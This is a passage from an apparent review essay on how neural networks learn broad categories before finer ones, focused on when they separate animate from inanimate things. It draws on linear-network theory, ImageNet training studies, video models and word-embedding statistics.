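Saxe and colleagues also derived an exception to the broad-first order. On a regular tree, the squared strength of a category's mode is an item's total similarity to members of its own category minus its total similarity to members of a sister category. If sister categories have opposite properties, their similarity is negative, so subtracting it strengthens the finer mode. This negative similarity also weakens the broader mode by lowering the total similarity within the broad category.

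A deep linear network can learn a finer distinction before a broad one. Suppose ten properties apply only to living creatures, and each is coded +1 if a creature has it, −1 if it has the opposite, and 0 for hammers and stones. If the woman and the dog agree on three and differ on seven, their similarity is 3 − 7 = −4. Suppose the hammer and the stone have ten properties of their own, coded the same way, and their similarity is also −4. The squared strength of the animate/inanimate mode is then 10 − 4 = 6, and that of the woman/dog mode is 10 + 4 = 14, so the network learns the woman/dog distinction first. On a regular tree, this happens only if sister categories resemble each other less than they resemble things on the other branch, as here, where −4 is less than 0. How the data encode an absent property also matters, because similarities can't be negative if absence counts as 0.

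Saxe and colleagues use the exception to explain why people often learn and name intermediate categories, such as "bird", before "animal" or "robin". The exception seems less likely to apply to a woman and a dog because, although they differ in many ways, they probably have more in common with each other than with a hammer.

A category may not have its own mode, because the modes depend on the whole table of items and properties, and a small change to the table can rearrange them. In one example, Saxe and colleagues added a single property, such as being brightly coloured, that only the canary and the rose had. The finer modes then stopped separating birds from fish and trees from flowers. Instead, they grouped the canary with the rose and the salmon with the oak, even though the salmon's own properties had not changed.

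A category can also be too weak for the network to find among unrelated items and properties. Saxe and colleagues measure its coherence as

coherence = [(p − q)² / q(1 − q)] × (items in category × properties in category) / √(all items × all properties)

where p is the chance that a member has one of the category's properties, and q is the chance of any other pairing of item and property. In a large table, the network doesn't learn the category at all if this number is 1 or less. Suppose there are 1,000 items and 1,600 properties, with p at 0.6 and q at 0.2, which makes the factor in square brackets equal to 1. A category of 40 items that share 40 properties has a coherence of about 1.26 and passes. One with 20 items and 20 properties has about 0.32 and fails.

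In the example with four items, the hammer is the only tool, so the mode that separates the hammer from the stone also serves as a tool mode. In real data, the category of tools might fail this test because, as Rogers and McClelland point out, tools share few properties.

### False beliefs between transitions

A network that learns one mode at a time goes through periods when it has learned the broad contrast but not the exceptions to it. Its prediction for one property of one item is a sum over modes, each contributing a × u × v. If some contributions are positive and others negative, and the network learns the modes at different times, the prediction can rise before it falls.

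In the worked example, only the woman speaks. After the network has learned what all four items share, its prediction for "the dog speaks" is 0.25, the average over the table. The animate/inanimate mode adds another 0.25, because half the animate things speak. The woman/dog mode then subtracts 0.5. The prediction peaks at about 0.47 near 1.9 τ, then falls back to the correct value of 0. The prediction for "the hammer breathes" also rises at first, peaking at about 0.36 before the animate/inanimate mode corrects it.

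Psychologists call such errors illusory correlations, and Saxe and colleagues compare them with a belief reported in children, that worms have bones. Children can't have learned this simply by accumulating facts, because no child has seen a worm's bones. In Saxe and colleagues' own example, the network partly predicts that a salmon can fly until it has separated fish from birds. Gradient descent takes the step that most reduces the total error over all items and properties, so the total never increases, but a step can still make one prediction worse.

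Researchers can test for these mistakes. A shallow network never makes them, because each of its predictions moves steadily towards the correct value. If a real network temporarily attributes human properties to dogs but not to hammers, it has probably learned the broad contrast before the finer one. The mistakes also make it harder to tell from a network's output when it learned a distinction, because the result depends on which property the researcher asks about.

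### Where the derivation holds

The solution assumes that the starting weights are small, that they are balanced between the layers, and that each mode starts out separate from the others. Small random weights approximately meet the last two conditions, but a network that has already learned a lot does not, so the formula can't be used to predict when a pretrained model will learn a new distinction.

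With larger or unbalanced weights, the feedback between layers can fail. Nam and colleagues consider a network in which one layer has much larger weights than the other. That layer hardly changes, the other does almost all the learning, and the network behaves much like a shallow one. Theorists call this the lazy regime, in contrast to the rich regime, in which the hidden states change substantially. A network can combine the two. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) reviews work on linear networks in which some modes develop lazily while others grow suddenly, as in the rich regime.

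The assumption of uncorrelated inputs is easier to relax. If the inputs vary along the same directions as the modes, each mode's learning time is inversely proportional to its strength multiplied by the input variance along its direction. A contrast that is faint in the input therefore takes longer to learn, even if many properties depend on it.

Saxe and colleagues illustrate this with a network that judges how much wider than tall a rectangle is. If width and height are strongly correlated across the training set, nearly all the rectangles are close to square, so the difference the network has to learn from is small. With a correlation of 0.9, learning takes about 32 times as long as with uncorrelated sides. In the same way, faces and fur might speed up the animate/inanimate split in an image network by making the two categories look very different, while toy dogs that look almost the same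 as real ones might delay it.

Adding hidden layers to a linear network slows learning somewhat, but each mode still follows an S-shaped curve. Saxe and colleagues found that every hidden layer represents both the broad and the fine distinctions, and that later layers represent them more strongly.

The learning rule matters more. In *Characterizing emergent representations in a space of candidate learning rules for deep networks*, Cao, Summerfield and Saxe (2020) trained linear networks on eight plants and animals with 15 properties while varying two features of the rule. One was the strength and sign of feedback from the output to the hidden layer. The other was the amount of Hebbian learning, which strengthens connections between units that are active together, whether or not that improves predictions. Ordinary gradient descent has almost no feedback of this kind and no Hebbian learning.

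Cao and colleagues measured the delay between learning one level of the hierarchy and the next, the number of sudden drops in the error, and the size of the illusory correlations. All three were prominent under gradient descent and similar learning rules, including contrastive Hebbian learning, which compares the network's activity during a free prediction with its activity when the outputs are set to the correct answers. The pattern also persisted with modest amounts of Hebbian learning or negative feedback.

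The broad-first order disappeared under strong Hebbian learning and under strongly negative feedback. With one strongly negative feedback rule, the network learned all but the finest level at about the same time. Networks still reached zero error under many of the rules that didn't produce the order, so success at the task doesn't guarantee it. However, the inputs had no hierarchy of their own, and Cao and colleagues note that Hebbian learning could produce the order when the inputs do have one.

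Developers of language models rarely use plain gradient descent either. For years most have used Adam, which rescales the step for each weight separately, and some have moved to a newer optimizer, Muon. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) reports that developers have adopted it for DeepSeek-V4 and other models. Muon applies something like an SVD to each update and gives all the directions in it equal size, so a strong mode no longer gets larger steps than a weak one.

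Dragutinović and colleagues describe a result, which they credit to Vasudeva and colleagues, for a simplified version of Muon. All modes grow at the same speed, and the time to complete one is proportional to √s, so the weakest finish first. In the worked example, when the woman/dog mode is complete, the animate/inanimate mode has reached only a third of its final strength, and all four hidden states are the same distance apart. Animate and inanimate groups form only afterwards, as the stronger mode continues to grow. This order is nearly the reverse of progressive differentiation, although the data and network are the same.

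Dragutinović and colleagues also tested the full Muon on a nonlinear image network. Every training picture showed a handwritten digit and one bright pixel, whose position also indicated the answer. They then tested which clue the network relied on by showing it pictures in which the two disagreed. With ordinary gradient descent on batches of pictures, the network relied on the digit alone for much longer, whereas with Muon it began to use both clues early. This is one small experiment with two features, but it suggests that the choice of optimizer can change the order of learning in nonlinear networks too. The point in training when a model learns a distinction may therefore not carry over to a model trained with a different optimizer.

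### From separate steps to a continuous front

In a small linear network with tiny starting weights, the loss falls in steps. After the network learns its strongest mode, it reaches a point where the gradient is almost zero but the loss is still far from its minimum. This point is called a saddle because the loss surface slopes down in some directions and up in others. The network stays near the saddle while the next mode grows from almost nothing. Then the loss drops and the network arrives near another saddle.

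Theorists call the whole process saddle-to-saddle learning. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) lists it among the proposed explanations for why many kinds of networks learn simple functions before complex ones. If the animate/inanimate mode were learned in its own separate step, it would be easy to tell when in training that happened.

Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026), in *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*, analysed very large networks that start from random directions, so the weights aren't initially aligned with the modes of the data, unlike in the exact solution above. Learning has two phases. During the first, the network's internal directions turn towards the modes of the data, while its predictions stay close to zero and the loss doesn't change. In the second, which begins much later if the starting weights are tiny, the strengths of the modes grow and the loss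 falls.

During the second phase, the network has learned every mode above a certain strength and none below it. If ρ is the scale of the starting weights, this threshold at time t is approximately ln(1/ρ)/(2t), in units where τ is 1. The threshold falls over time, so the network learns stronger modes before weaker ones. With only a few modes, the loss falls in steps. With a very large number of modes of every strength, the steps merge and the loss falls without plateaus.

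This supports the predicted order but makes it harder to tell when the network learns animacy. Martin and colleagues call the loss "a poor clock" because the network can do much of its learning about directions before the loss changes. A probe can amplify small differences, so it might detect animacy well before the output depends on it. If real data contain thousands of modes, animacy could still be among the first learned without visibly changing the loss curve, so a researcher would have to track that mode individually.

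Greenspan and colleagues argue that saddle-to-saddle learning best describes early training and simple or low-dimensional problems. In larger networks it mixes with noisy effects that involve many dimensions at once, and a network can begin in one regime and end in another. They cite evidence from Hoogland and colleagues that small language models learn in approximately this way early in training, but they don't extend the claim to all of training. This restriction only slightly weakens a prediction about animacy, because if the animate/inanimate mode is strong, the network should learn it early, when the linear picture is most likely to hold. The picture is less reliable for weaker distinctions, such as the one between tools and other objects, which the network should learn later.

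Nam and colleagues are more optimistic, and want theorists to exhaust what layered linear models can explain before turning to nonlinearity. Their best evidence for the timing comes from a nonlinear two-layer network that had to learn many separate logical tasks, some much more frequent than others. They built the tasks into a linear model and calibrated it on the first task alone, and it predicted when the network would learn the rest. But they had defined the tasks as separate skills. A language model isn't given a list of distinctions to learn, and animacy overlaps with many others, such as whether a noun is a name.

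Like Rumelhart's network, the linear network can't represent agency as a role in an event. Saxe and colleagues list binding items to roles in events among the phenomena that require nonlinear processing. The derivation therefore makes a prediction about animacy but not about agency.

### The argument in four premises

The case for an early, datable separation of animate from inanimate things has this form:

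1. A network learns the strong modes of its data before the weak ones.
2. Animate/inanimate is a strong mode of the data that real networks learn from.
3. Real networks behave enough like linear ones for the same order to hold.
4. The separation is distinct enough for researchers to date it.

If all four hold, a network separates people and animals from objects before it draws finer distinctions within either group, and researchers can find out when that separation happens.

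Premise 1 is a theorem for linear networks trained by gradient descent from small starting weights, but the simplified version of Muon shows that it can fail under another optimizer. Premise 2 is a claim about photographs and texts, so no theorem about learning can establish it, and the worked example shows that a few extra properties can make a split happen earlier or later. Premise 3 is most plausible early in training. Premise 4 could fail even if the other three are true, because a network can learn a mode first but gradually, or the mode can reach the hidden states long before it affects the output.

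## When image networks tell animals from artefacts

ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, is a good test of the broad-first order because its categories form a known tree. Its usual training set has about 1.2 million pictures in 1,000 classes, such as "tabby cat" and "strawberry". Each class is a noun in WordNet, a database that links English nouns to broader ones, so "tabby cat" leads to "cat" and eventually to "animal". A network normally trains only on the 1,000 narrow labels, which don't indicate that a tabby is an animal. If it still learns to tell animals from artefacts before it can tell one animal from another, the order predicted for linear networks also holds in a large nonlinear one.

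### Two blocks of mistakes

Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues (2017), in *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?*, noticed this order while studying errors. A confusion matrix records how often a network mistakes each class for every other class. When they reordered the matrices of several trained networks to put similar classes next to each other, two large blocks appeared, one of natural things, such as animals and plants, and one of artefacts, such as vehicles and devices. More than 98 per cent of the mistakes were between classes in the same block.

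They then trained AlexNet, an early convolutional network (one that applies the same small filters all over a picture), and inspected its confusion matrix during training. The two blocks were visible after the first epoch. During the second, they became clearer and subgroups emerged within them. This timing is coarse, because an epoch is about 4,700 updates at 256 pictures per update, and the blocks could have formed at any point during the first epoch. The split also differs slightly from that between animate and inanimate things, since plants are grouped with animals.

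Some artefacts form a tighter group than others. Alsallakh and colleagues found units in a later layer that could separate wheeled vehicles from other classes. They found no such units for devices, which they attribute to the variety within that group. Rogers and McClelland's account predicts a similar difficulty for tools.

### How soon broad groups separate

In *Hypernym Bias*, Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin (2025) measured the order in which networks learn broad and narrow categories. A hypernym is a broader term, as "animal" is for "dog". The researchers tested three convolutional networks (ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and MobileNet-V3) and ViT-B/16, which uses the transformer design behind most language models. They trained each network on the 1,000 narrow labels, then grouped its predictions into broad categories. If a network labels a tabby as a bulldog, the narrow label is wrong but the broad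 one, "animal", is right.

WordNet's top level classes 522 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories as artefacts and 398 as animals. The researchers put the other 80 in a third group, which includes fungi, geological formations and ImageNet's only three categories of people. Broad answers are easier to get right by luck, so the researchers also sorted the categories at random into three groups of the same sizes. With either grouping, a random guess weighted by group size is right about 44 per cent of the time. If a network learns the real groups sooner than the random ones, the cause must be something the real groups' members have in common.

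ResNet-50 reached 95 per cent of its best accuracy on the real groups after 6 of its 200 epochs, but needed 64 epochs to do so on the random groups. Its best accuracy on the real groups was 97.7 per cent, so by epoch 6 it was grouping about 93 per cent of pictures correctly. Accuracy also rose faster on the real groups in the other three networks. One of them, MobileNet, trained with RMSprop, an optimizer similar to Adam, so the order doesn't depend on plain gradient descent. None of the networks trained with Muon, for which the simplified theory predicts nearly the reverse order.

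*Hypernym Bias* also gives the times for finer groups in ResNet-50:

| Pictures | Number of groups | Epochs, real groups | Epochs, random groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3 | 6 | 64 |
| All | 72 | 31 | 114 |
| Animals only | 2 | 6 | 46 |
| Animals only | 3 | 12 | 96 |
| Animals only | 4 | 13 | 105 |
| Animals only | 7 | 20 | 109 |
| Animals only | 8 | 25 | 114 |
| Animals only | 18 | 48 | 114 |

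Finer groups generally take longer, as predicted. But ResNet-50 needed 6 epochs to divide the animals in two, the same as it needed to separate animals, artefacts and everything else. These figures therefore don't settle whether animals separate from artefacts before the first split among animals. An epoch is a coarse unit, the mixed third group may have slowed the three-way split, and 95 per cent of the best accuracy marks when learning is nearly complete, not when it starts.

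Malashin and colleagues took their top groups from WordNet, so their result doesn't establish that animal versus artefact is the strongest contrast in the pictures. The two blocks are better evidence for that because they come from the networks' own mistakes.

The effect was weaker on CIFAR-100, a smaller collection with 20 broad groups of only five classes each. It also appeared when Malashin and colleagues trained BERT, a pretrained language model, to sort encyclopedia entries. BERT had presumably learned the broad distinctions during pretraining, so that experiment can't show when a network first learns them.

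### Clusters that form and then fade

Malashin and colleagues tracked the network's hidden states as well as its answers. They sampled pictures from every class, measured how often a picture of one class lay within a given distance of at least one picture of another, and averaged over many distances. They converted the resulting similarity between each pair of classes to a distance and compared it with the number of steps between the two classes in WordNet. In the top layers of ResNet-50, the correlation rose steeply during the first five epochs, peaked at about 0.6 in the middle of training and then fell.

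They made these measurements after applying UMAP, which maps the hidden states to ten dimensions and is designed to keep neighbours together. Plain distances in the original space didn't show even the expected growth in separation between classes, so the result depends partly on using UMAP.

The late fall agrees with the linear theory, in which the animate and inanimate groups are tightest midway through training. Malashin and colleagues also trained a larger network, ResNet-152, for 350 epochs, until it made almost no errors on its training pictures. The pictures of each class gathered into their own cluster, a tendency called neural collapse, and information about which classes are related gradually faded. *DevBench* (2024) reports a decline that may be related in OpenCLIP, a network that learns to match pictures with captions. Across 32 checkpoints, its hidden states matched human judgments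 of object similarity less and less. The fading of broad groups could explain this, but *DevBench* didn't test it.

It is less clear why networks learn the broad groups early. Alsallakh and colleagues attribute this to the early layers, which settle within the first two epochs and, in their tests, already separate broad groups almost as well as the output does. Malashin and colleagues disagree. In ResNet-18, a probe on the first block of layers put 73.2 per cent of pictures in the right broad group, compared with 95.5 per cent for the last block. So the early layers hold much of the information that separates the groups, but not enough to account for the network's accuracy.

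Malashin and colleagues also tested whether networks first recognise broad groups from blurry outlines and only later use fine detail. If so, blurring the pictures should do less harm early in training, but it didn't. They suggest instead that features common to many classes get more training because they are active more often. This explanation is close to Rogers and McClelland's coherent covariation, though the experiments don't test it directly.

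### Animacy or only looks

A network could sort nearly all of ImageNet into animals and artefacts by visible features, such as fur against metal or curves against straight edges, without any general category of living things. Human vision also relies on such features to some extent. *Contributions of early and mid-level visual cortex to high-level object categorization* cites experiments in which people distinguished animals from objects better than chance in pictures that kept only simple features. *Cortical topographic motifs emerge in a self-organized map of object space* describes "texforms", distorted pictures that keep an object's texture and rough form but make it unrecognisable. Texforms still produce the large-scale pattern in the human visual cortex that separates animals from objects.

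Zeman, Ritchie and colleagues (2019), in *Representations of dissociated shape and category in deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, point out that shape and category usually go together in natural pictures, so a network might use shape alone. Verosky and Cheung (2024), in *Characteristics of the emergence of category selectivity in convolutional neural networks*, reduced this overlap with grey pictures of round and elongated animals and objects, matched for simple image statistics. Two versions of ResNet-50 still sorted 92 to 98 per cent correctly. When the pictures contained only coarse or only fine detail, however, accuracy fell to between 53 and 80 per cent. The networks used more than overall shape, but what they used was fragile. (The "emergence" in the title runs from one layer to the next in trained networks, not over training.)

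Objects shaped like animals are a harder test. Duyck and colleagues used 33 of them, 33 animals and 33 ordinary objects, and measured how far apart the three kinds were in a network's last layer. They compared AlexNet after ordinary ImageNet training with networks whose training or design resembled human vision in some respect. In the table, 1 is the average distance between two pictures, and a smaller number means the network represents the two kinds as more alike.

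| Network | Lookalikes to animals | Lookalikes to objects |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet training | 1.18 | 0.77 |
| Extra training with lookalikes labelled as animals | 0.53 | 1.47 |
| Extra training on animate/inanimate, no lookalikes | 1.62 | 0.38 |
| Extra training on faces, bodies and objects | 1.52 | 0.38 |
| Pictures with altered textures, to favour shape | 1.17 | 0.81 |
| More natural everyday categories (Ecoset) | 1.15 | 0.81 |
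| Added feedback connections | 1.21 | 0.73 |
| CLIP, trained on pictures with text | 1.02 | 1.02 |

The ordinary network grouped the lookalikes with objects, and only explicit training on lookalikes put them with animals. Training AlexNet on the animate/inanimate distinction without lookalikes moved the lookalikes even closer to objects. The networks with extra training have few outputs, which pushes their distances towards the extremes, but the direction of the shifts is clear. CLIP placed the lookalikes halfway between animals and objects.

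People's brains respond differently from image networks. Chen, Leys and colleagues (2023), in *The representational dynamics of the animal appearance bias in human visual cortex*, recorded electrical activity from the scalp and found that the first responses to objects that look like animals strongly resembled responses to animals. Signals reflecting what the objects really were came later and were weaker. Duyck and colleagues suggest that people acquire this tendency because they grow up with toys and ornaments meant to represent animals.

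A cow-shaped cup is inanimate, so AlexNet's grouping is correct under a strict definition. The difference between its grouping and people's therefore doesn't show that it fails to distinguish animate from inanimate things. The result also counts against the simplest version of the "only looks" explanation, since a network that relied on overall shape would have put the cup with the cow. A preference for texture doesn't explain the result either, because training on altered textures barely changed the distances. But AlexNet could still rely on other visible clues, such as a handle or a rim.

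In *Perceiving animacy in 'identical' images*, Boger and Firestone (2026) used a stricter method. They tested people with visual anagrams, computer-generated pictures that look like an animal in one orientation and an object in another, so nearly all the simple features stay the same. They conclude that human vision represents animacy itself, not just those features. Testing a network on the same pictures at different training checkpoints could show whether it does too, and when it begins to.

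### Training on eight broad classes

Networks can also be trained on broad distinctions alone. In *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) took a trained network and found the direction along which its hidden states for ImageNet pictures varied most. They split the pictures at the median along that direction to get two classes. Splitting again along a second direction gave four classes, and a third gave eight. They then trained new networks from random weights on sets of 2 to 64 classes made this way.

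The study compared the networks with brain scans of eight people, electrode recordings from two macaques, and 4.7 million judgments in which people picked the odd one out of three objects. For each pair of pictures, it calculated how much the responses to the two pictures differed in the network and how much they differed in the brain, then correlated the two sets of differences. It did the same with the human judgments.

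Networks trained on as few as eight classes agreed with the visual cortex of both species as well as or better than an otherwise identical network trained on 1,000 classes. They also agreed with human judgments better than every other network in the comparison, including CLIP. Training on broad classes with about 1 per cent of the pictures still led to better agreement with human judgments than training on 1,000 classes with all of them. Having few classes isn't enough by itself, since networks trained on classes based on raw pixel values agreed with the brain data less well than an untrained network did.

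In another version, Mehta and Bonner built eight classes by hand from three contrasts: natural or artificial, small or large, and indoor or outdoor. A network trained on these classes matched the 1,000-class one on the human brain scans and exceeded it on the judgments. Broad distinctions close to animal versus artefact therefore help organise a network's hidden states in a human-like way.

This doesn't show when the distinctions emerge during training, because Mehta and Bonner supplied them as labels and tested finished networks. A network trained on eight classes also isn't equivalent to an ordinary network early in training. Keeping only the strongest directions in a 1,000-class network's hidden states did not reproduce the eight-class network's agreement with the brain.

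### What still pictures leave out

*Disentangling five dimensions of animacy in human brain and behaviour* (Jozwik, Najarro and colleagues, 2022) separates being alive, looking like an animal, having agency, being able to move and being unpredictable. A photograph directly shows only whether something looks like an animal. A network trained on a picture of a carpenter at work labelled "hammer" learns to name the hammer, but the label doesn't identify who is using it. Removing the labels doesn't solve this. According to *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex*, networks trained without category labels develop units that respond most to faces and more to animals than to objects, but this is still a distinction between kinds of thing.

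Video can show whether a thing starts moving by itself, which still pictures can't. *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* (2025) uses this cue in short sequences of icons, where an actor that changes position between the first two frames counts as animate. The experimenters trained one of the models on this distinction before its main task, so the order of learning isn't a finding.

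The most relevant checkpoint study is Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*. They trained a network on 868 hours of video from cameras that 34 young children wore on their heads. It received one frame and a tenth of the next, and had to predict the rest. They then tested several abilities over 200,000 training steps and recorded when each had made 80 per cent of its total improvement:

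| Ability | Share of training |
|---|---|
| Judging which of two points is further away | 4.6% |
| Predicting simple physical interactions | 8.7% |
| Tracking the motion of points | 17.4% |
| Outlining whole objects | 69.8% |

Aw and colleagues warn that this order partly reflects the difficulty and scoring of the tests. None of the tests measures whether the network treats people or animals differently from objects, so the study doesn't show when that distinction emerges in training.

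One result, from the physics test, comes close to agency. When a hand pushes, lifts or pulls an object, some of the network's attention heads (components that pass information between parts of the picture) consistently follow the hand as the network predicts how the object will move. But the test reveals the hand's new position and hides the object's, so the hand is the best available clue whether or not the network has a category of agents. Aw and colleagues also don't report when in training these heads appear. Comparing a hand and a rolling ball that push the same cup, at successive training checkpoints, would show whether and when the network starts to distinguish an agent from an inanimate cause.

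## What text statistics predict about animacy

A language model receives only text, so animacy can be a strong mode of its data only if animate and inanimate nouns appear in clearly different contexts. Hand-made property tables guarantee a difference because the people who write them list breathing and moving as properties, but ordinary text may not contain a clear one. Nouns and verbs also appear in different contexts, as do words about war and words about cooking, and these differences may be stronger than the one between animate and inanimate nouns.

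### Small networks that predict the next word

*Finding Structure in Time* (Elman, 1990) showed that a network can recover animacy from word order alone. The network was recurrent: it processed one word at a time, received its own previous hidden state along with each new word, and predicted the next word. A program generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words, such as "woman smash plate", from a vocabulary of 29 nouns and verbs. Each word had its own input unit, like the items in Rumelhart's network.

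After six passes through the sentences, Elman froze the weights, averaged the hidden states for each word over all its occurrences, and grouped the words by the distance between their averages. Verbs formed one large group and nouns the other. The nouns divided into animate and inanimate, and the animate nouns into humans and animals.

This grouping describes the finished network, though it resembles the broad-first order. Elman tracked only the prediction error during training, so the experiment doesn't show whether animate nouns separated from inanimate ones before humans separated from animals. In the linear theory, wide gaps between groups usually reflect strong modes, so the grouping is at best indirect evidence about timing.

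Elman had built this contrast into the program that generated the sentences. Its templates allowed only animate nouns as subjects of "eat", "see" and "smash", while inanimate nouns could be subjects only of verbs such as "move" and "break". The network still had to discover these classes. Real text is less strict and allows inanimate subjects with some of the same verbs, as in "acid eats metal" and "waves smash boats".

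Another problem, which Tony Plate pointed out to Elman, is that averaging hidden states over contexts could bring nouns of the same class together even in an untrained network. This is because a recurrent network's hidden state depends on the preceding words, and nouns of the same class tend to follow the same words. Elman checked for this by grouping the more than 27,000 individual hidden states without averaging, and obtained the same tree. Repeating the analysis on the untrained network would be a more direct check and show how much of the grouping came from training.

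In *Structured Semantic Knowledge Can Emerge Automatically from Predicting Word Sequences*, Huebner and Willits (2018) trained two kinds of recurrent network on about 5 million words that American adults spoke to children up to age 3. One kind was like Elman's. The other, the LSTM, has gates that help it retain information over longer stretches of text.

Huebner and Willits measured prediction before and after training but studied word meaning only in the trained networks. Before training, the Elman-type networks' predictions were as uncertain as a choice among about 4,100 equally likely words, the whole vocabulary. After training, they were as uncertain as a choice among about 44. In the trained networks, the direction along which the hidden states varied most accounted for 18 per cent of the variation and separated nouns from other words. The second, with 13 per cent, separated verbs from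 interjections and sound words, which often occur alone. The third contrasted eating with playing.

The networks did learn something about animacy, though it isn't among these three directions. When Huebner and Willits compared the average hidden states of 720 nouns in 29 categories, the categories of living things formed one group, and toys, tools and vehicles belonged to another. The five nearest neighbours of "dog" were "squirrel", "fox", "horse", "tiger" and "wolf". So animacy seems to be a pattern in this corpus, but a weaker one than grammar or everyday activity.

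### Word2vec learns topics first

*Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* (Karkada, Simon and colleagues, 2025) derives an order of learning directly from the statistics of real text. It studies word2vec, a 2013 algorithm that gives each word a single fixed vector. Training raises the dot product of two words' vectors when the words occur near each other in the text, and lowers it when the words are paired at random.

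The exact word2vec loss is hard to analyse, so Karkada and colleagues made two simplifications. They replaced the loss with a polynomial that is accurate while the vectors are small, and they weighted the word pairs so that errors on all pairs count equally. Apart from constants, the loss then becomes a sum over all pairs of words:

loss = Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ − Mᵢⱼ)²

Mᵢⱼ = 2 (Pᵢⱼ − Pᵢ Pⱼ) / (Pᵢⱼ + Pᵢ Pⱼ)

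Here wᵢ is the vector for word i, Pᵢⱼ is the probability that words i and j occur near each other, and Pᵢ Pⱼ is what that probability would be if words occurred independently. The entry in M for "woman" and "decided" is 0 if they occur near each other as often as they would by chance, 1 if they do so three times as often as that, and −2 if they never do.

M has the same words in its rows and its columns, so each mode needs only one list of positions, called an eigenvector, instead of separate lists for items and properties. The strength of the mode is its eigenvalue, λ. From small random starting vectors, the model learns the modes one at a time, and each takes a time of about

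t = (1/λ) ln(λ/ε)

where ε is its starting strength. This is the same form as in the deep linear network, but here it comes from a real language task, and the derivation makes no assumptions about the text.

The simplified model behaves much like the original. Karkada and colleagues trained both on 2 billion tokens of English Wikipedia with a vocabulary of 10,000 words. On a standard test of analogies, such as man is to woman as king is to queen, the simplified model scored 65.1 per cent and word2vec 68.0 per cent. Their strongest modes also matched closely. The first three in the simplified model were topics:

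| Mode | Some of the nearest words | Topic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | tom, jones, david, frank | Biography |
| 2 | government, council, appointed, republic | Government |
| 3 | bay, adjacent, located, junction | Geography |

A later mode concerned war, with words such as "combat" and "artillery". By about the hundredth mode, the nearest words had no obvious theme.

The biography mode comes closest to animacy, because names refer to people. But dogs probably appear in biographies hardly more often than hammers, so this mode might separate the woman from the dog before any mode separates the dog from the hammer. The network would then learn a distinction among animate things before it learned the distinction between animate and inanimate things.

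Topics also group people with the things they use. Soldiers and rifles appear in the same articles, so both probably lie near the same end of the war mode. A network that had learned only topics would place "soldier" nearer to "rifle" than to "nurse", grouping an agent with a tool rather than with another agent.

Karkada and colleagues also examined grammatical and semantic contrasts, such as the difference between the vectors for "went" and "going". Each contrast lay mostly along a handful of strong modes. As the model learned more modes, the part of the difference shared by all word pairs in a contrast first grew relative to the variation between pairs, then shrank. Animacy has no such natural pairs, since a word like "woman" has no inanimate counterpart. But if animacy is also spread over several modes, the model will learn it in several steps rather than at a single point in training.

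Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, offer a formula for what makes a contrast strong. In their model, every word has a set of two-valued attributes, such as royal or not royal, and each attribute affects independently which words occur together. Each attribute then has its own mode. If the effects are weak, the strength of that mode is roughly proportional to

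s / (1 − p)²

where p is the share of the text made up of words with the rarer value, and s is how far above chance two such words occur together. Suppose animate words make up a tenth of a text. The factor 1/(1 − p)² is then 1.23, compared with 4 for an attribute that divides the text in half. Animacy would need an s more than three times as large to rank equally. This is only a rough guide, because animacy applies to nouns and not to verbs or prepositions, so it can't be independent of grammar as the model requires.

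### Grammar comes first when word order counts

Word2vec ignores word order, which a language model can't do. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, therefore analysed a different table. It has a row for each word and a column for each context, meaning the text so far. An entry is 1 if the word ever follows that context in the training data and 0 otherwise. They then centred the table by subtracting each column's average.

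Suppose the vocabulary consists of "woman", "dog", "hammer" and "stone", and only the first two ever follow "She greeted the". The column for that context has the entries 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5, which separate the animate nouns from the inanimate ones. If all four nouns follow "She saw the", every entry in that column is 0, and the context contributes nothing to the separation.

The table records whether a word follows a context, not how often. A single "the stone decided" in a fairy tale would count as much as a thousand sentences about women deciding. Fiction could therefore make the contrast between animate and inanimate nouns less clear, even if such sentences are very rare.

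A language model's score for a word is the dot product of the word's readout vector and the context's hidden state. Zhao and Thrampoulidis assume that training can set the hidden state for each context freely. Under this assumption, the table of scores is the product of two adjustable matrices, one for words and one for contexts, as in a linear network with one hidden layer. The learning time of each mode is therefore again inversely proportional to its singular value.

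In a real model, the same weights compute the hidden states for all contexts, so a change that helps with one context also affects others. The timing result also assumes a squared loss instead of the usual logarithmic loss, and very small starting weights that are already aligned with the modes. In experiments, Zhao and Thrampoulidis found that strong modes also grew first with the usual loss, and that random starting weights made little difference, but they proved neither. Their analysis also assumes that the hidden states have at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has words. Language models normally have far fewer dimensions, and Zhao and Thrampoulidis suspect that such models learn only the strongest modes.

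They illustrated the theory with sentences of the form "The organism that [attribute] is [subject]", using attributes such as "grows roots" and subjects such as "tulip" and "dog". The strongest mode of the table of subjects and attributes separates animals from plants, and the next separates mammals from other animals. A two-layer transformer trained on these sentences distinguished animals from plants by epoch 20. It learned finer groups, such as things that live in water, between epochs 40 and 200. As in Rumelhart's network, the only inanimate things were plants, and the facts came from a hand-made table.

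Zhao and Thrampoulidis got a different result with less artificial text, using 1,000 words and 10,000 short contexts from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The strongest mode had no clear meaning alone, but combined with the next one it picked out verbs. Adding another mode separated past from present tense. Combinations of the first five to seven modes also picked out prepositions and proper names.

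These results come from the table, not from a model during training, so it is only a hypothesis that a language model learns to recognise verbs before it learns tenses. Zhao and Thrampoulidis suggest that grammar dominated partly because their samples were small and their contexts simple. They found more groups based on meaning in the word vectors of GPT-2, a language model trained on far more text.

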